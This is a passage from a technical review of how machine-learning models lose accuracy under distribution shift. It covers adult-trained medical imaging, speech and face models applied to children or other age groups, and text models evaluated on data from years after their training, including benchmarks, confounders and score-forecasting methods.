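The fall from about 92% to about 78% applies only to the two best models, RAD-DINO and MedCLIP. The average score on children was between 61% and 69%, depending on the depth of adaptation. With linear probing, BioViL-T scored 81% on adults but 39% on children, which is worse than guessing. Adult scores were also a poor guide to how other models performed on children. With linear probing, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP were two points apart on adults but 18 points apart on children.

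Deeper adaptation raised the average score by 8.3 points on children and 3.8 points on adults. But it lowered the scores of MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP on children by about three points each and hardly changed RAD-DINO's. RAD-DINO and DINOv2 have the same architecture, but RAD-DINO's pretraining used chest X-rays and DINOv2's used general images. With linear probing, RAD-DINO lost 13 points on children and DINOv2 lost 26, while with full fine-tuning both lost about 14. Pretraining on chest X-rays may therefore matter most when little of the network adapts to the task, though the two models' pretraining methods also differed.

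Some scores on children varied greatly between training runs. For DenseNet-121 with full fine-tuning, the standard deviation was 7.9 points on children and 0.5 on adults. Testing only on adults would not have revealed that some runs were much worse for children than others.

Performance at a fixed decision threshold fell even further. Inácio and colleagues measured it with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sick patients that a model finds and the share of its positive calls that are right. For MedCLIP with linear probing, macro-F1 was 59.0% on adults and 25.8% on children. Such a drop can come partly from a disease being rarer in the children tested. A test that flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones has an F1 of 84% if half the patients are sick, but 59% if one in ten is. In *Unraveling the Effects of Age-Based Distribution Shifts on Medical Image Classifiers*, Alhamoud,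 Ghunaim and colleagues also stress that class imbalance affects the measured drops.

### Confounders in the benchmark

The adult and child test X-rays came from different collections, so the imaging equipment and settings may also have differed.

The adult and child labels did not match exactly. Inácio and colleagues merged three kinds of childhood pneumonia into one label and dropped chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which PediCXR does not list. They also left out eight of PediCXR's 15 labels because the adult data had no equivalent. A child whose only condition was one of those eight would be marked negative for all five remaining labels. A prediction of "other diseases" for that child would count as wrong, even though the child did have another disease.

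The number of annotators is a third confounder, since three radiologists labelled each adult training image but only one labelled each child's image. Counting a disease as present when any of the three reported it identifies more true cases but also includes every false positive. If each radiologist wrongly reported a disease in 5% of healthy patients, independently of the others, about 14% of healthy adults would be wrongly labelled as having it.

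Errors in the children's labels would lower the measured AUROC even for a perfect model. Let $a$ be the share of X-rays recorded as positive that are really negative, and $b$ the share recorded as negative that are really positive. A model that ranked every truly positive X-ray above every truly negative one would score

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{a+b}{2}.$$

If the label error rates were $a=20\%$ and $b=2\%$, which are invented figures, a perfect model would score 89%. Errors of this size could explain much of a 14-point gap if the adult test labels were almost all correct.

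The benchmark compares adult-trained models' scores on adults and children but includes no child-trained model. Even with perfect labels, a lower score on children could therefore reflect the shift in age or the difficulty of children's X-rays. PediCXR has 7,728 training images, so researchers could train one model on those and another on 7,728 adult images, then test both on the same children.

### Adult-trained and child-trained models on the same scans

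Kirscher, Faisan and colleagues (2025), in *PSAT*, made this kind of comparison for models that outline organs on CT scans. They trained one model on 937 adults and another on 236 children, then tested both on 64 other children. The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures how well a model's outline $A$ overlaps an expert's outline $B$:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

A perfect match scores 100% and no overlap scores 0%. The last two columns split each drop as in a test-to-test comparison.

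| Organ | Adult model on adults | Adult model on children | Child model on children | Drop from difficulty | Drop from shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 81 | 13 | 62 | 19 | 49 |
| Duodenum | 85 | 44 | 75 | 10 | 31 |
| Small intestine | 92 | 55 | 84 | 8 | 29 |
| Bladder | 92 | 66 | 90 | 2 | 24 |
| Oesophagus | 95 | 64 | 80 | 15 | 16 |
| Pancreas | 90 | 74 | 83 | 7 | 9 |
| Left kidney | 94 | 95 | 97 | −3 | 2 |

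For most of these organs, the shift accounted for more of the drop than difficulty did. The child-trained model had a quarter as much training data, so the true effect of the shift may be larger. But its training scans came from the same collection as the test scans, so some of its advantage may come from shared scanners and annotators.

On a second test set of 50 children from another hospital, the child-trained model's lead on the oesophagus shrank from 16 points to 7, which suggests that familiarity with the collection explained part of the lead. But it still led by 18 points on the bladder and 41 on the prostate, so training on children helped even when the test scans came from elsewhere.

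The adult model performs poorly on children partly because their organs are smaller. A two-year-old's prostate may have a tenth of the volume of an adult's. When Kirscher and colleagues artificially shrank organs by up to half their volume during training on adults, the bladder score rose from 66% to 80% on the first group of children and from 66% to 84% on the second. The prostate score in the first group rose only from 13% to 24%, so shrinking adult organs was not a sufficient substitute for training on children.

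A model trained on adults can lose accuracy because of the shift to children even if it scores higher on children than on adults. Laborie and colleagues describe a brain-outlining model by Bermudez and colleagues that scored 82% on children, compared with 76% in an earlier test on adults. After further training on children, it scored 90%. Comparing only the adult and child scores would have suggested that the original model had no problem with children. The test set included only a handful of children, however.

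### The scoping review and the nodule studies

Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of adult-trained imaging tools, whose test datasets each included 30 to 7,357 children. All but two studies reported worse performance in children. One of the two tested a program that outlines structures in the head and neck, and found that it worked equally well for children who lay in a standard position. The other tested a program that judges whether thyroid nodules are malignant. Its AUROC was 91 to 93% in children, close to the 92 to 94% from earlier studies of adults.

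The review counts 16 separate groups of children, but the evidence for a general pattern probably comes from fewer, because some studies drew on the same data. Two pneumonia studies used the same 5,856 X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou, and two organ-outlining studies drew on the same public collection of 359 CT scans. Two studies of lung outlines also seem to share 161 X-rays.

The largest drops were in programs that find lung nodules (small, round spots) on CT scans. In one study from the review, Hardie and colleagues tested two such programs on 59 children. At two false alarms per scan, the older program's sensitivity (the share of nodules it found) was 83.9% in adults and 68.4% in children. The newer program, based on deep learning, was better than the older one in adults, at 95.5%, but worse in children, at 53.1%.

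But the children's nodules were also smaller, averaging 5.4 millimetres in diameter, compared with 11.0 in adults. A difference in size can cause a large drop in sensitivity even if a program detects nodules of the same size equally well in both age groups. Suppose it finds 50% of small nodules and 95% of large ones in patients of any age. If 20% of adults' nodules and 70% of children's are small, its sensitivity will be 86% in adults and 63.5% in children.

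Salman and colleagues ran a commercial nodule detector on scans of 30 patients aged 12 to 18. On thin-slice images, it found 39% of all nodules, and 68% when nodules too small for the software's stated limits were excluded. Published figures for adults range from 68% to 100%, so nodule size may explain most of the gap between adults and children, but the wide range makes it hard to tell how much of the gap remains. A fairer comparison would match adults' and children's nodules by size.

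### Commercial chest X-ray software

Lunit INSIGHT is a commercial program that looks for several kinds of abnormality on adult chest X-rays. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) ran it on 2,273 X-rays of patients up to 18 years old at a Korean hospital. Sensitivity here is the share of abnormal X-rays that the program identified, and specificity is the share of normal X-rays that it did not flag. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

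| X-rays included | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, all findings | 2,273 | 67.2% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| All ages, without enlarged hearts | 2,273 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 89.5% |
| Ages 3 and over, without enlarged hearts | 1,514 | 86.4% | 97.9% | 96.9% |
| Ages 0 to 2, without enlarged hearts | 759 | about 53% | about 84% | about 75% |

Shin and colleagues left out enlarged hearts because the definition depends on age. An adult's heart counts as enlarged if it takes up more than 50% of the width of the chest, but the limit for a newborn is 60%. The program flagged a three-month-old's heart that took up exactly 50%. Leaving out enlarged hearts slightly lowered sensitivity, so the rise in sensitivity from 67.2% to 86.4% came entirely from excluding the youngest children.

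The published figures imply that about 28% of X-rays at ages 0 to 2 had a finding, compared with about 9% at older ages. But the program did worse on both sick and healthy children in the younger group, so the higher rate of disease does not explain its lower sensitivity and specificity. In one four-month-old, it mistook the normal thymus gland for two kinds of lung abnormality.

Two features of the design may have inflated these scores. The radiologist who supplied the correct answers could see the program's output, which may have biased some answers towards it. Shin and colleagues also chose which ages to exclude after seeing where the errors were, so the 96.9% accuracy may not hold for children over two at another hospital.

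*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested the same program in Germany and excluded children under two from the start. Among 958 children aged 2 to 14, sensitivity was 87.5% and specificity 82.3%. The program found a similar share of abnormalities at ages 2 to 6 (88.1%) and 7 to 14 (86.2%), but specificity was 74.0% in the younger group and 90.3% in the older one. The main effect of younger age among these children was therefore more false alarms.

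A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the program's threshold. The program scores each finding from 0 to 100 and by default flags scores above 15. Agarwal and colleagues found that a threshold of 44.5 worked best in children. This threshold raised specificity to 92.4% and lowered sensitivity to 80.0%, though they chose and tested it on the same patients.

A 2024 Korean study by Shin's group, which Laborie and colleagues include in their review, reached the opposite conclusion. Its best thresholds were below 15: 14 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), 11 for a collapsed lung and 6 for fluid around the lungs. The two results may be compatible, because Agarwal and colleagues set one threshold for all findings together, and an X-ray with seven scores has seven chances of a false alarm. The Korean study also included children under two, for whom lowering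 the threshold raised sensitivity for a collapsed lung only from 50% to 60%, so the program's training data may matter more than its threshold.

### Whether performance rises steadily with age

Laborie and colleagues conclude that adult-trained systems had the greatest performance deficits in children aged two and under, across all types of task. The evidence is strong for some tasks, such as outlining the lungs on X-rays. In a study by Candemir and colleagues, a program trained on adults to do this had a Dice score of 95% on adults, 94% at ages 11 to 17, 83% at ages 2 to 10 and 37% under age two.

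A comparison with child-trained models suggests that the shift itself is largest in infants. Rajaraman and colleagues trained versions of a lung-outlining network on X-rays of either children or adults and tested them all on children. Under age two, the child-trained version scored 93% and the adult-trained versions scored between 64% and 88%. At ages 2 to 10, training on adults worked as well as training on children, and at ages 11 to 17 it worked slightly better. But these test groups contained only 11 to 17 X-rays each.

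The review contains no evidence about lung nodule detection in infants. The youngest patient in its three nodule studies was four, and two of those studies included only patients aged 12 to 18. So the large drops in nodule detection occurred in older children, who look more like adults.

Models trained on adults do not always perform better on older children than on younger ones. In *From Adult Renal Masses to Pediatric Wilms Tumors*, de Boer, Buser and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline kidney growths on MRI scans of adults aged 38 to 74. They tested it on 45 children aged seven months to nine years with Wilms tumour, the most common childhood kidney cancer. They expected the model to do better on older children, but its Dice score did not rise systematically with age.

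The adult-trained model's median Dice score was 86% on adults and 85% on children, so the usual measure of the shift, the drop from adults to children, was one point. A model trained on children scored 90% on the same children's scans, which would make the effect of the shift about five points. The children's tumours had a median volume of 200 millilitres, compared with 15 for the adults' growths. Large tumours are usually easier to outline, so this difference may have hidden most of the adult model's loss.

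The adult model also missed the tumour entirely in five of the 45 children. In three of those five, all under ten months old, it produced no outline. Age may therefore matter a great deal in the first year and little afterwards, though a modest trend at later ages would be easy to miss with only 45 patients.

### Speech recognition by age

Developers of speech recognition systems measure errors with the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if a system adds many words. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) report in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that published studies seem to agree that systems make more errors on children's speech, but disagree about older adults.

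Current speech-recognition models differ widely in accuracy on children's speech. *KIRA* (2026), which describes a reading-screening system, compares seven models on 3,027 recordings of children. The best one, a version of Parakeet, had a word error rate of 13.9%, while Whisper-Large-v3 had 38.1%. Fine-tuning lowered Parakeet's rate to 8.8%, so unfamiliar speech caused at least a third of its errors, although the model may have adapted partly to the style of the recordings rather than to children's voices.

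Younger children are harder for these systems even after fine-tuning. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a speech recognition system for children reading in Bambara, a West African language, lowered the error rate for readers under ten from 56% to 29%, still well above the rate for older readers. The test set had only 93 recordings from this group, compared with 527 from ages 10 to 15. The later classroom trials included no readers under ten, so they did not measure how well the system works in use for the group with the highest error rate.

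Recording conditions can matter as much as age. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes one system with an error rate of 18% for children aged three to five and 12% for adults in the same collection of recordings. In another study, which used recordings from noisy preschool classrooms, the lowest error rate for children of the same ages was 57.8%. Comparing quiet recordings of adults with noisy recordings of children would make the effect of age look much larger than it is. Testing on adults and children from the same recordings reduces this problem, but the two groups may still say different things.

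Health may explain some of the disagreement about older adults. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that Whisper was less accurate for older people with dementia. People with cognitive impairment tend to speak more slowly and quietly and to pause more often. Error rates could therefore differ between two groups of 75-year-olds simply because dementia is more common in one.

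### Face analysis by age

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests commercial programs that estimate age from a photograph. These tests measure how errors vary with age, but they do not test how well adult-trained programs work on children, because the companies choose their own training data and some may include photographs of children. The programs also predict age itself, so the correct answers differ between age bands.

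Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested age-estimation programs on about eleven million photographs from sources such as visa applications, police records and border crossings in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a report that NIST has since updated. A program's error for an age band can depend heavily on the kind of photograph. For people aged 18 to 24, one of the best programs was wrong by an average of 1.9 years on police photographs and 3.0 years on visa photographs. Another program's average error was 2.8 years on police photographs and 10.5 years on visa photographs.

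NIST uses other age bands for other purposes. In its "Challenge 25" test, a program makes an error if it estimates that someone aged 14 to 17 is over 25. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives the lowest error rate in May 2026 as 1.7%, plus or minus one point. For services aimed at ages 13 to 16, the best program in October 2024 had an average error of 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. The same program had a false positive rate of 8.3% for children aged 8 to 12. These bands follow legal and commercial age limits, so they may not match the ages at which faces change most.

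Face recognition programs decide whether two photographs show the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares their false match rates for people over 65 and people aged about 20 to 35. Each program has one threshold, set so that it wrongly matches different people in about 3 of every 100,000 comparisons overall. NIST divides the older group's false match rate by the younger group's, separately for each sex in each of five regions of birth, and takes the geometric mean of the ten ratios. Differences in sex or region between the two age groups therefore cannot explain the result.

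False matches can be more common in one age group even when every photograph is sharp. NIST notes that this can happen if a program's training data contain too few people from that group. Grother, who leads many of these evaluations, lists children among the remaining sources of error in face recognition.

### Choosing age bands

A single score for "children" depends on the mix of ages in the test set. In the Korean test of Lunit INSIGHT, a third of the X-rays came from children aged two and under, and accuracy excluding enlarged hearts was 89.5%. If only a tenth had come from that age group, accuracy would have been about 95% with the same performance at each age. The benchmark by Inácio and colleagues has the same weakness, since its main results combine all children into one group.

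The boundary between age groups matters too. Shin and colleagues grouped two-year-olds with infants, while the lung-outlining studies grouped them with ten-year-olds. Of the errors in the Korean test, 15.1% were at age two and 2.5% at age three. Unless the hospital had far fewer three-year-old patients, the error rate fell between those ages, and a band from 2 to 10 would have hidden the drop. Even a band from birth to age two might be too wide for the kidney model, which produced no outline for three babies under ten months.

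Researchers often choose age boundaries for practical reasons. Agarwal and colleagues divided their patients at age seven partly because this gave two groups of similar size. Park and colleagues merged neighbouring ages in their face dataset until each group had enough photographs. Such choices make the scores more precise, but they may combine ages at which a system performs very differently. Narrow bands in the first few years of life and wider ones later would fit most of the imaging evidence better.

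Each age band also needs enough speakers. Herron and colleagues estimate that detecting a ten-point difference in word error rate takes about 35 speakers per band. They recommend merging bands that are unlikely to differ, such as people in their forties and fifties, whose voices change little. Researchers can compare these bands before merging them to check for confounders. If a system does much worse on speakers in their fifties than on those in their forties, the likely cause is a difference in accents, recording quality or health, and the same problem may affect the comparison between adults and children.

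## Tests of text models on later years

Dates are easier to obtain than ages because most text is dated, so researchers can train a model on text written up to a cutoff date and score it on text from later months or years. This is close to what happens after deployment, when a model works on text newer than its training data. The usual measure is the drop from a model's score on unseen text from the training years to its score on later text. This drop also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets of text.

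A model's accuracy can fall sharply over time. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that estimated flu cases from web searches. It worked very well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted twice as many cases as there were.

### Fixed and moving cutoffs in Wild-Time

Wild-Time is a benchmark with six tasks built from five datasets of time-stamped examples. Two of the tasks use text. In one, a model sorts HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2018 into 11 news categories. In the other, it reads the titles of arXiv preprints from 2007 to 2022 and sorts the papers by main subject into 172 categories. The remaining tasks use yearbook photographs, satellite images and hospital records.

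The benchmark has two protocols. *Eval-Fix* uses a single cutoff. Headline models train on 2012 to 2015 and face a test on 2016 to 2018, while title models train on 2007 to 2016 and face a test on 2017 to 2022. If $R_t$ is the score in test year $t$ and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of test years, the two results are

$$\text{Avg}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}R_t,\qquad \text{Worst}=\min_{t\in\mathcal{T}}R_t.$$

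The worst year matters to an operator who plans to use a model for years without retraining it.

*Eval-Stream* moves the cutoff forward one year at a time. A model is trained on headlines up to 2013 and tested on those from 2014 to 2016. It is then trained on headlines from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 to 2017, and so on. For paper titles, each test covers the next six years. This protocol simulates yearly model updates and shows whether results depend on the choice of cutoff. Eval-Fix is simpler and quicker, so Yao and colleagues use it for their main results.

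The table gives average scores under Eval-Fix for ordinary training. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for death in hospital, which is scored by AUROC. The last column gives the score on the same later data after training on data from all years.

| Task | Unseen data from training years | Later years | Later years, after training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| News category from headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
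| Subject from paper title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |
| Sex from yearbook photo | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |

Scores fell on all six tasks, by an average of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores, although the paper's abstract gives the average drop as 20%.

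For both text tasks, most of the drop seems to come from unfamiliar years rather than harder examples. Adding later years to the training data recovered 7.7 of the 9.0 points lost on headlines and 6.2 of the 7.8 lost on titles, though some of this recovery may come from having more training data. Yao and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not explain the drop on any of their tasks, but their check does not support this for hospital readmission, where training on all years lowered the score.

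These drops are also larger than they would be in a typical dated dataset. For each dataset, Yao and colleagues tried cutoffs that left between 40% and 80% of the data for training, and kept the one with the largest drop. They left out a weather dataset, which covers a single year, because adding the later months to the training data raised the score only from 46.1% to 47.6%. Selecting for large drops suits a benchmark for testing remedies, but it means that Wild-Time cannot be used to estimate how often models lose accuracy over time.

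### Methods meant to prepare a model for later years

Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with 12 other methods, and none was consistently better across the six tasks. On headlines, the ten methods that apply to text all scored within one point of ordinary training. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO used overlapping runs of years as their groups. On paper titles they scored 42.3%, 35.8% and 39.1%, compared with 45.9% for ordinary training.

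The clearest exception was the simplest alternative, training on the years in order instead of mixing them together, so that the most recent years influence the model most. This yearly fine-tuning scored 50.3% on paper titles from later years, 4.4 points more than ordinary training, and it led by 3.5 to 4.5 points with three different pretrained networks. It seems to gain accuracy on later years but lose it on earlier ones. In a version of the test with less training data, it scored 3.2 points lower than ordinary training on unseen titles from the training years and 2.8 points higher on later titles.

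Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested a more ambitious idea. If a developer saves a copy of a model after each month of training, the sequence of copies may show where its parameters are heading. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters after month $t$. One method extends the latest change into the future:

$$\tilde{\theta}_{t+\delta}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}.$$

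Here $\Delta t$ is the time between the two copies, $\delta$ is how far ahead the prediction is, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose one parameter was 0.50 in January and 0.52 in February. With a step of one month, extrapolation gives 0.54. Another method averages the copies, which gives 0.51, and a third shrinks the latest parameters slightly, for instance from 0.52 to 0.515.

None of these methods consistently did better than the latest copy. Madaan and colleagues tested them on four Wild-Time datasets and on news articles, where the models had to predict text or write summaries. Shrinking the parameters was the only method that did no harm on the news tasks, but it did poorly on the Wild-Time data. Extrapolation failed on news summaries even when they used future data to choose $\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ was often below one and sometimes negative, so moving the parameters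 back towards their earlier values would have worked better than moving them forward.

An earlier method had seemed to extrapolate successfully, but it used unlabelled future text and tuned its settings on labelled future data, neither of which a developer has at deployment. Madaan and colleagues chose all settings using past data in their main tests, which may explain why their results were worse.

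Retraining on new data helped. Madaan and colleagues compared a news-summary model that stopped training in January 2012 with one they updated every month. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower for better models. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. On text from later months, the older model's perplexity was about 30% higher than the updated model's. The updated model had also trained on more text, so recency may not explain the whole difference.

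### Amazon and Yelp reviews by year

Time had a much smaller effect on Amazon reviews. Koh and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict star ratings using a million reviews from 2000 to 2013, then tested it on 20,000 reviews from 2014 to 2018. Accuracy on these later reviews was 76.0% on average and 75.4% in the worst year. Accuracy on the training reviews was 75.0%, so there was no visible drop.

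Koh and colleagues had no unseen reviews from the training years for comparison. But models usually do at least as well on their training data as on new data of the same kind, so the later reviews were probably easier. A test-to-test comparison accounts for this difference in difficulty. A second model, trained on reviews from 2014 to 2018, scored higher than the first in every test year. Its accuracy was 76.1% versus 75.4% for 2014, and 77.1% versus 76.3% for 2016. The largest difference was 1.1 points, for 2018.

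With about 4,000 test reviews per year, a one-point difference in a single year could be partly chance. But the difference was in the same direction in all five years, so the shift probably lowered accuracy slightly. An operator who watched only the yearly scores would have missed this, because those scores did not fall.

The same test on Yelp reviews found a larger gap. A model trained on reviews from 2006 to 2013 was up to 3.1 points less accurate on reviews from 2014 to 2019 than a model trained on the later years. The gap was again largest in 2018. Koh and colleagues considered the drops on both sites modest. The official Amazon task in WILDS tests models on new reviewers instead of later years.

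Both tests may understate the effect of time. BERT came out in 2018, so its general pretraining text could include writing from after the 2013 cutoff. The first model was not trained on later reviews, but its pretraining may have included some of the later vocabulary.

Holzinger and Colletti found a larger effect on Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. They trained a model on all reviews up to each cutoff, tested it on every period and arranged the results in a matrix. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the score of a model trained up to period $i$ and tested on period $j$. With an error measure, where lower is better, the loss over time is

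$$\text{Decay}=\operatorname{mean}_{j>i}M_{ij}-\operatorname{mean}_i M_{ii}.$$

The rise in error of up to 0.128 for recurrent networks is a decay of this kind. It is measured from an error of at least 0.680 on unseen reviews from the latest training period. Like other train-to-train drops, it may partly reflect harder reviews. The extra weight on rare ratings could also make changes in negative reviews more visible than in the test by Koh and colleagues.

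Holzinger and Colletti recommend considering a model's stability as well as its initial score, because the models with the lowest initial error decayed fastest. But a steadier model can still have a higher average error on later reviews. A simple network that ignores word order decayed by only 0.075 to 0.089, yet its later error averaged about 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.82 of the fastest-decaying recurrent network. DeBERTa-v3, the most stable model, started from a higher error and averaged at least 0.85. The recurrent networks fell behind only on the most distant years, so stability matters most to an operator who will not retrain for a long time.

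### Tasks where vocabulary or facts change

People praise and criticise products in much the same words as ten years ago, so a model trained on old reviews can still classify new ones. Other tasks depend more on recent events. In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues showed that language models get worse at predicting text the longer after their training period it was written. They argued that every test of a language model should include text from after that period.

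Concept shift can occur in research papers when a change in vocabulary changes which label a title should get. According to Yao and colleagues, "neural network attack" was at first mostly a phrase from computer security, but later became common in machine learning. A model that had learned to classify titles containing the phrase as security would be wrong increasingly often.

The effect of such changes may depend on the number of categories and how much text the model is given. Holzinger and Colletti used only seven of arXiv's 176 subject categories and gave their models the abstract as well as the title. Most models lost about three points of AUROC on later papers, although two pretrained encoders lost 6.5 and 7.3. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the losses were small because most of their models used word representations from a pretrained network, RoBERTa, which already contained the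 vocabulary. This means that, for models with early cutoffs, the pretraining data already covered part of the later period.

Changes in the law can make an old answer wrong. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant objecting to the termination of a lease on grounds of hardship had to send a signed letter. Since January 2025, an email has been enough. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built 312 questions around amendments like this one. Some questions concern events after a model's training cutoff, and answering them requires the new rule. Others concern older events, to which the old rule still applies. One of these is about a blood test that a police officer ordered in March 2017, five months before a new rule would have allowed it without a judge.

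Without outside sources, the models did very badly on amendments made after their cutoff. Web search did not help reliably, and it often led models to apply current law to older events. The best remedy was to work out when the events happened and give the model only the versions of the law in force at that time. But every question in this set depends on an amendment, so the results do not show how often a lawyer's ordinary questions would get an outdated answer.

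Prior and colleagues also describe a similar test in medicine by Vladika and colleagues, with questions about treatments and claims on which the evidence has changed. Eight large language models did much worse when the answer required the latest evidence, and often gave the older conclusion. Most of the medical text models learn from comes from older publications, so a model may give an outdated answer even when its training data contain the newer one.

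### One language model for each year

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how fast text changes without choosing a particular task. They trained a separate language model on each year of web text, using three large collections that begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. Each model had 411 million parameters and trained on about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so differences in the amount of training data cannot explain the results.

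Let $L(s,t)$ be the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on text from year $s$. The loss is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. Thomas and colleagues define the *excess loss* as

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t).$$

For each pair of years, this method compares one test loss with another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on text from 2015 has a loss of 3.15 on 2015 text and 3.10 on 2020 text, while a model trained on text from 2020 has a loss of 3.00 on 2020 text. The first model appears to improve over time, but its excess loss on the 2020 text is 0.10, which corresponds to a perplexity about 11% higher than the second model's. The drop in the first model's loss is realistic, since Thomas and colleagues found that web text became easier to compress over the years, and compressible text tends to be easier to predict.

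In all three collections, excess loss rose smoothly as the gap between the training and test years grew. Models trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one also did worse than models trained on the later year and tested on the earlier one. One likely reason is that people in 2020 still wrote about the events of 2015, so training text from 2020 covered both years. Deployed models face the harder case, because they are trained on past text and used on later text.

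### Predicting a model's next score

If text changes gradually, a score on recent text should predict next year's performance better than a score on old text. Most benchmarks, however, average over examples from many years. Thomas and colleagues tested alternatives to averaging on 12 dated datasets, which include questions about news, medical abstracts, patents, court decisions and software vulnerabilities. They scored 13 open models from four families, six of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

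They then predicted each score from earlier ones. The simplest methods use the average of all past scores or only the most recent score. Exponential smoothing is a compromise that gives older scores less weight. If a model scores 50%, 60% and 70% in three successive months, the average predicts 60% for the fourth and the most recent score predicts 70%. Exponential smoothing predicts 62.5% if each new score gets half the weight. Chronos-2, the most complex method in the comparison, is a foundation model for forecasting. The table gives the average error of each method in percentage points.

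| Prediction from | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Most recent score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using only the most recent year instead of all past years reduced the error by about a third, or 1.1 points. Chronos-2 was hardly better than using the most recent year, so an operator with yearly scores gains little from a complex forecast. For monthly scores, all the forecasting methods did better than the most recent score alone. Monthly scores are based on fewer examples, so they probably vary more by chance, and combining several reduces this variation.

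Better predictions should also help an operator choose between models. With yearly data, using the most recent score or Chronos-2 roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two points worse than the best available model. The most extreme case was assigning paper titles to subjects, where averaging the scores from all past years selected Llama-3.1-70B in each of 11 test years, although Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. The average still included the early years, when Llama had done better.

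With monthly data, however, choosing by the most recent score worked worse than choosing by the average, even though the most recent score gave more accurate predictions. Less accurate predictions can still select the better model, because an error that is the same for every model doesn't affect their order. If two models will score 70% and 72%, predictions of 65% and 67% are each five points too low but select the right model, while predictions of 71.5% and 70.5% are each only 1.5 points off but select the wrong one. When Thomas and colleagues removed the error common to all 19 models in each month, the most recent score's advantage in accuracy over the average shrank from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2's shrank only from 38% to 23%.

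Old test data lose their value faster in some fields than in others. In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained some models on all past web text and others on only the last five years, then used past scores to predict which would do better in the following year. Predictions based on scores from the most recent year were right in 97% of cases. With five-year-old scores, accuracy fell to 51% on general web text, about the same as chance, but on medical and scientific papers it stayed about as high as with recent scores.

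### Changes that can pass for drift

A model's score can change from year to year for reasons other than the model becoming outdated. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, on StreamingQA, a dataset of questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. Both did better on questions about later articles. The dataset ends years before GPT-5.6 came out, so it does not test either version on events after its release. Scores may have risen because the web contains more text about recent events than about those of 2007, or because the later questions are easier.

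On SCIDOCA, where a model must identify which paper a passage cites, both versions did worse on later papers. The drop could also be due to the task getting harder. The model chooses from all the papers cited in the article, so longer reference lists in later articles would add wrong answers. Reporting the number of candidates for each year, or scoring only articles with similar numbers of candidates, would show how much this affects the results.

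Changes in how people collect text can also look like changes in how people write. All three web collections draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In 2017, Common Crawl began to include many more sites, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. The sharpest yearly changes in the mix of topics also came in 2017. A model trained on text from 2016 may therefore do poorly on text from 2018 because the text comes from different sites. This could also explain part of the asymmetry over time, if training on a wider range of sites made later models better at handling unfamiliar text.

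AI-written text is a more recent source of change. In the two collections that extend beyond 2022, an AI-text detector found a sharp rise in such text after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and typical phrases such as "rich tapestry" also became much more common. Much of the change in web text began before then, so AI-written text cannot be the main cause. It cannot explain the asymmetry in the third collection either, because that collection ends in 2022. But in newer datasets, a model's loss on later text may depend partly on how much of that text is AI-written.

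Wild-Time dates each paper by the last update to its record rather than by its first submission, so a paper submitted in 2012 and revised in 2018 counts as a 2018 paper. Such papers make the later years look more like the earlier ones, which could hide some of the shift.

The mix of labels also changes over time in all the Wild-Time datasets. Thomas and colleagues kept the mix constant in a test on Reddit posts, where two versions of Gemma 3 had to recognise fake combinations of image and title. Each year from 2012 to 2019 had 10,000 posts, half of them fake. Both models did substantially better on later years. The label mix cannot explain this trend because it was the same every year, and a training cutoff cannot explain it because the models' training data extended to August 2024. A change in the difficulty of the fakes still could.

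### Dated and refreshed question sets

A model may also have seen test items from before its training cutoff, along with their answers. If it scores lower on items from after the cutoff, this may be because it memorised the earlier ones rather than because the world has changed. The usual solution is to keep adding new questions and record when each one appeared.

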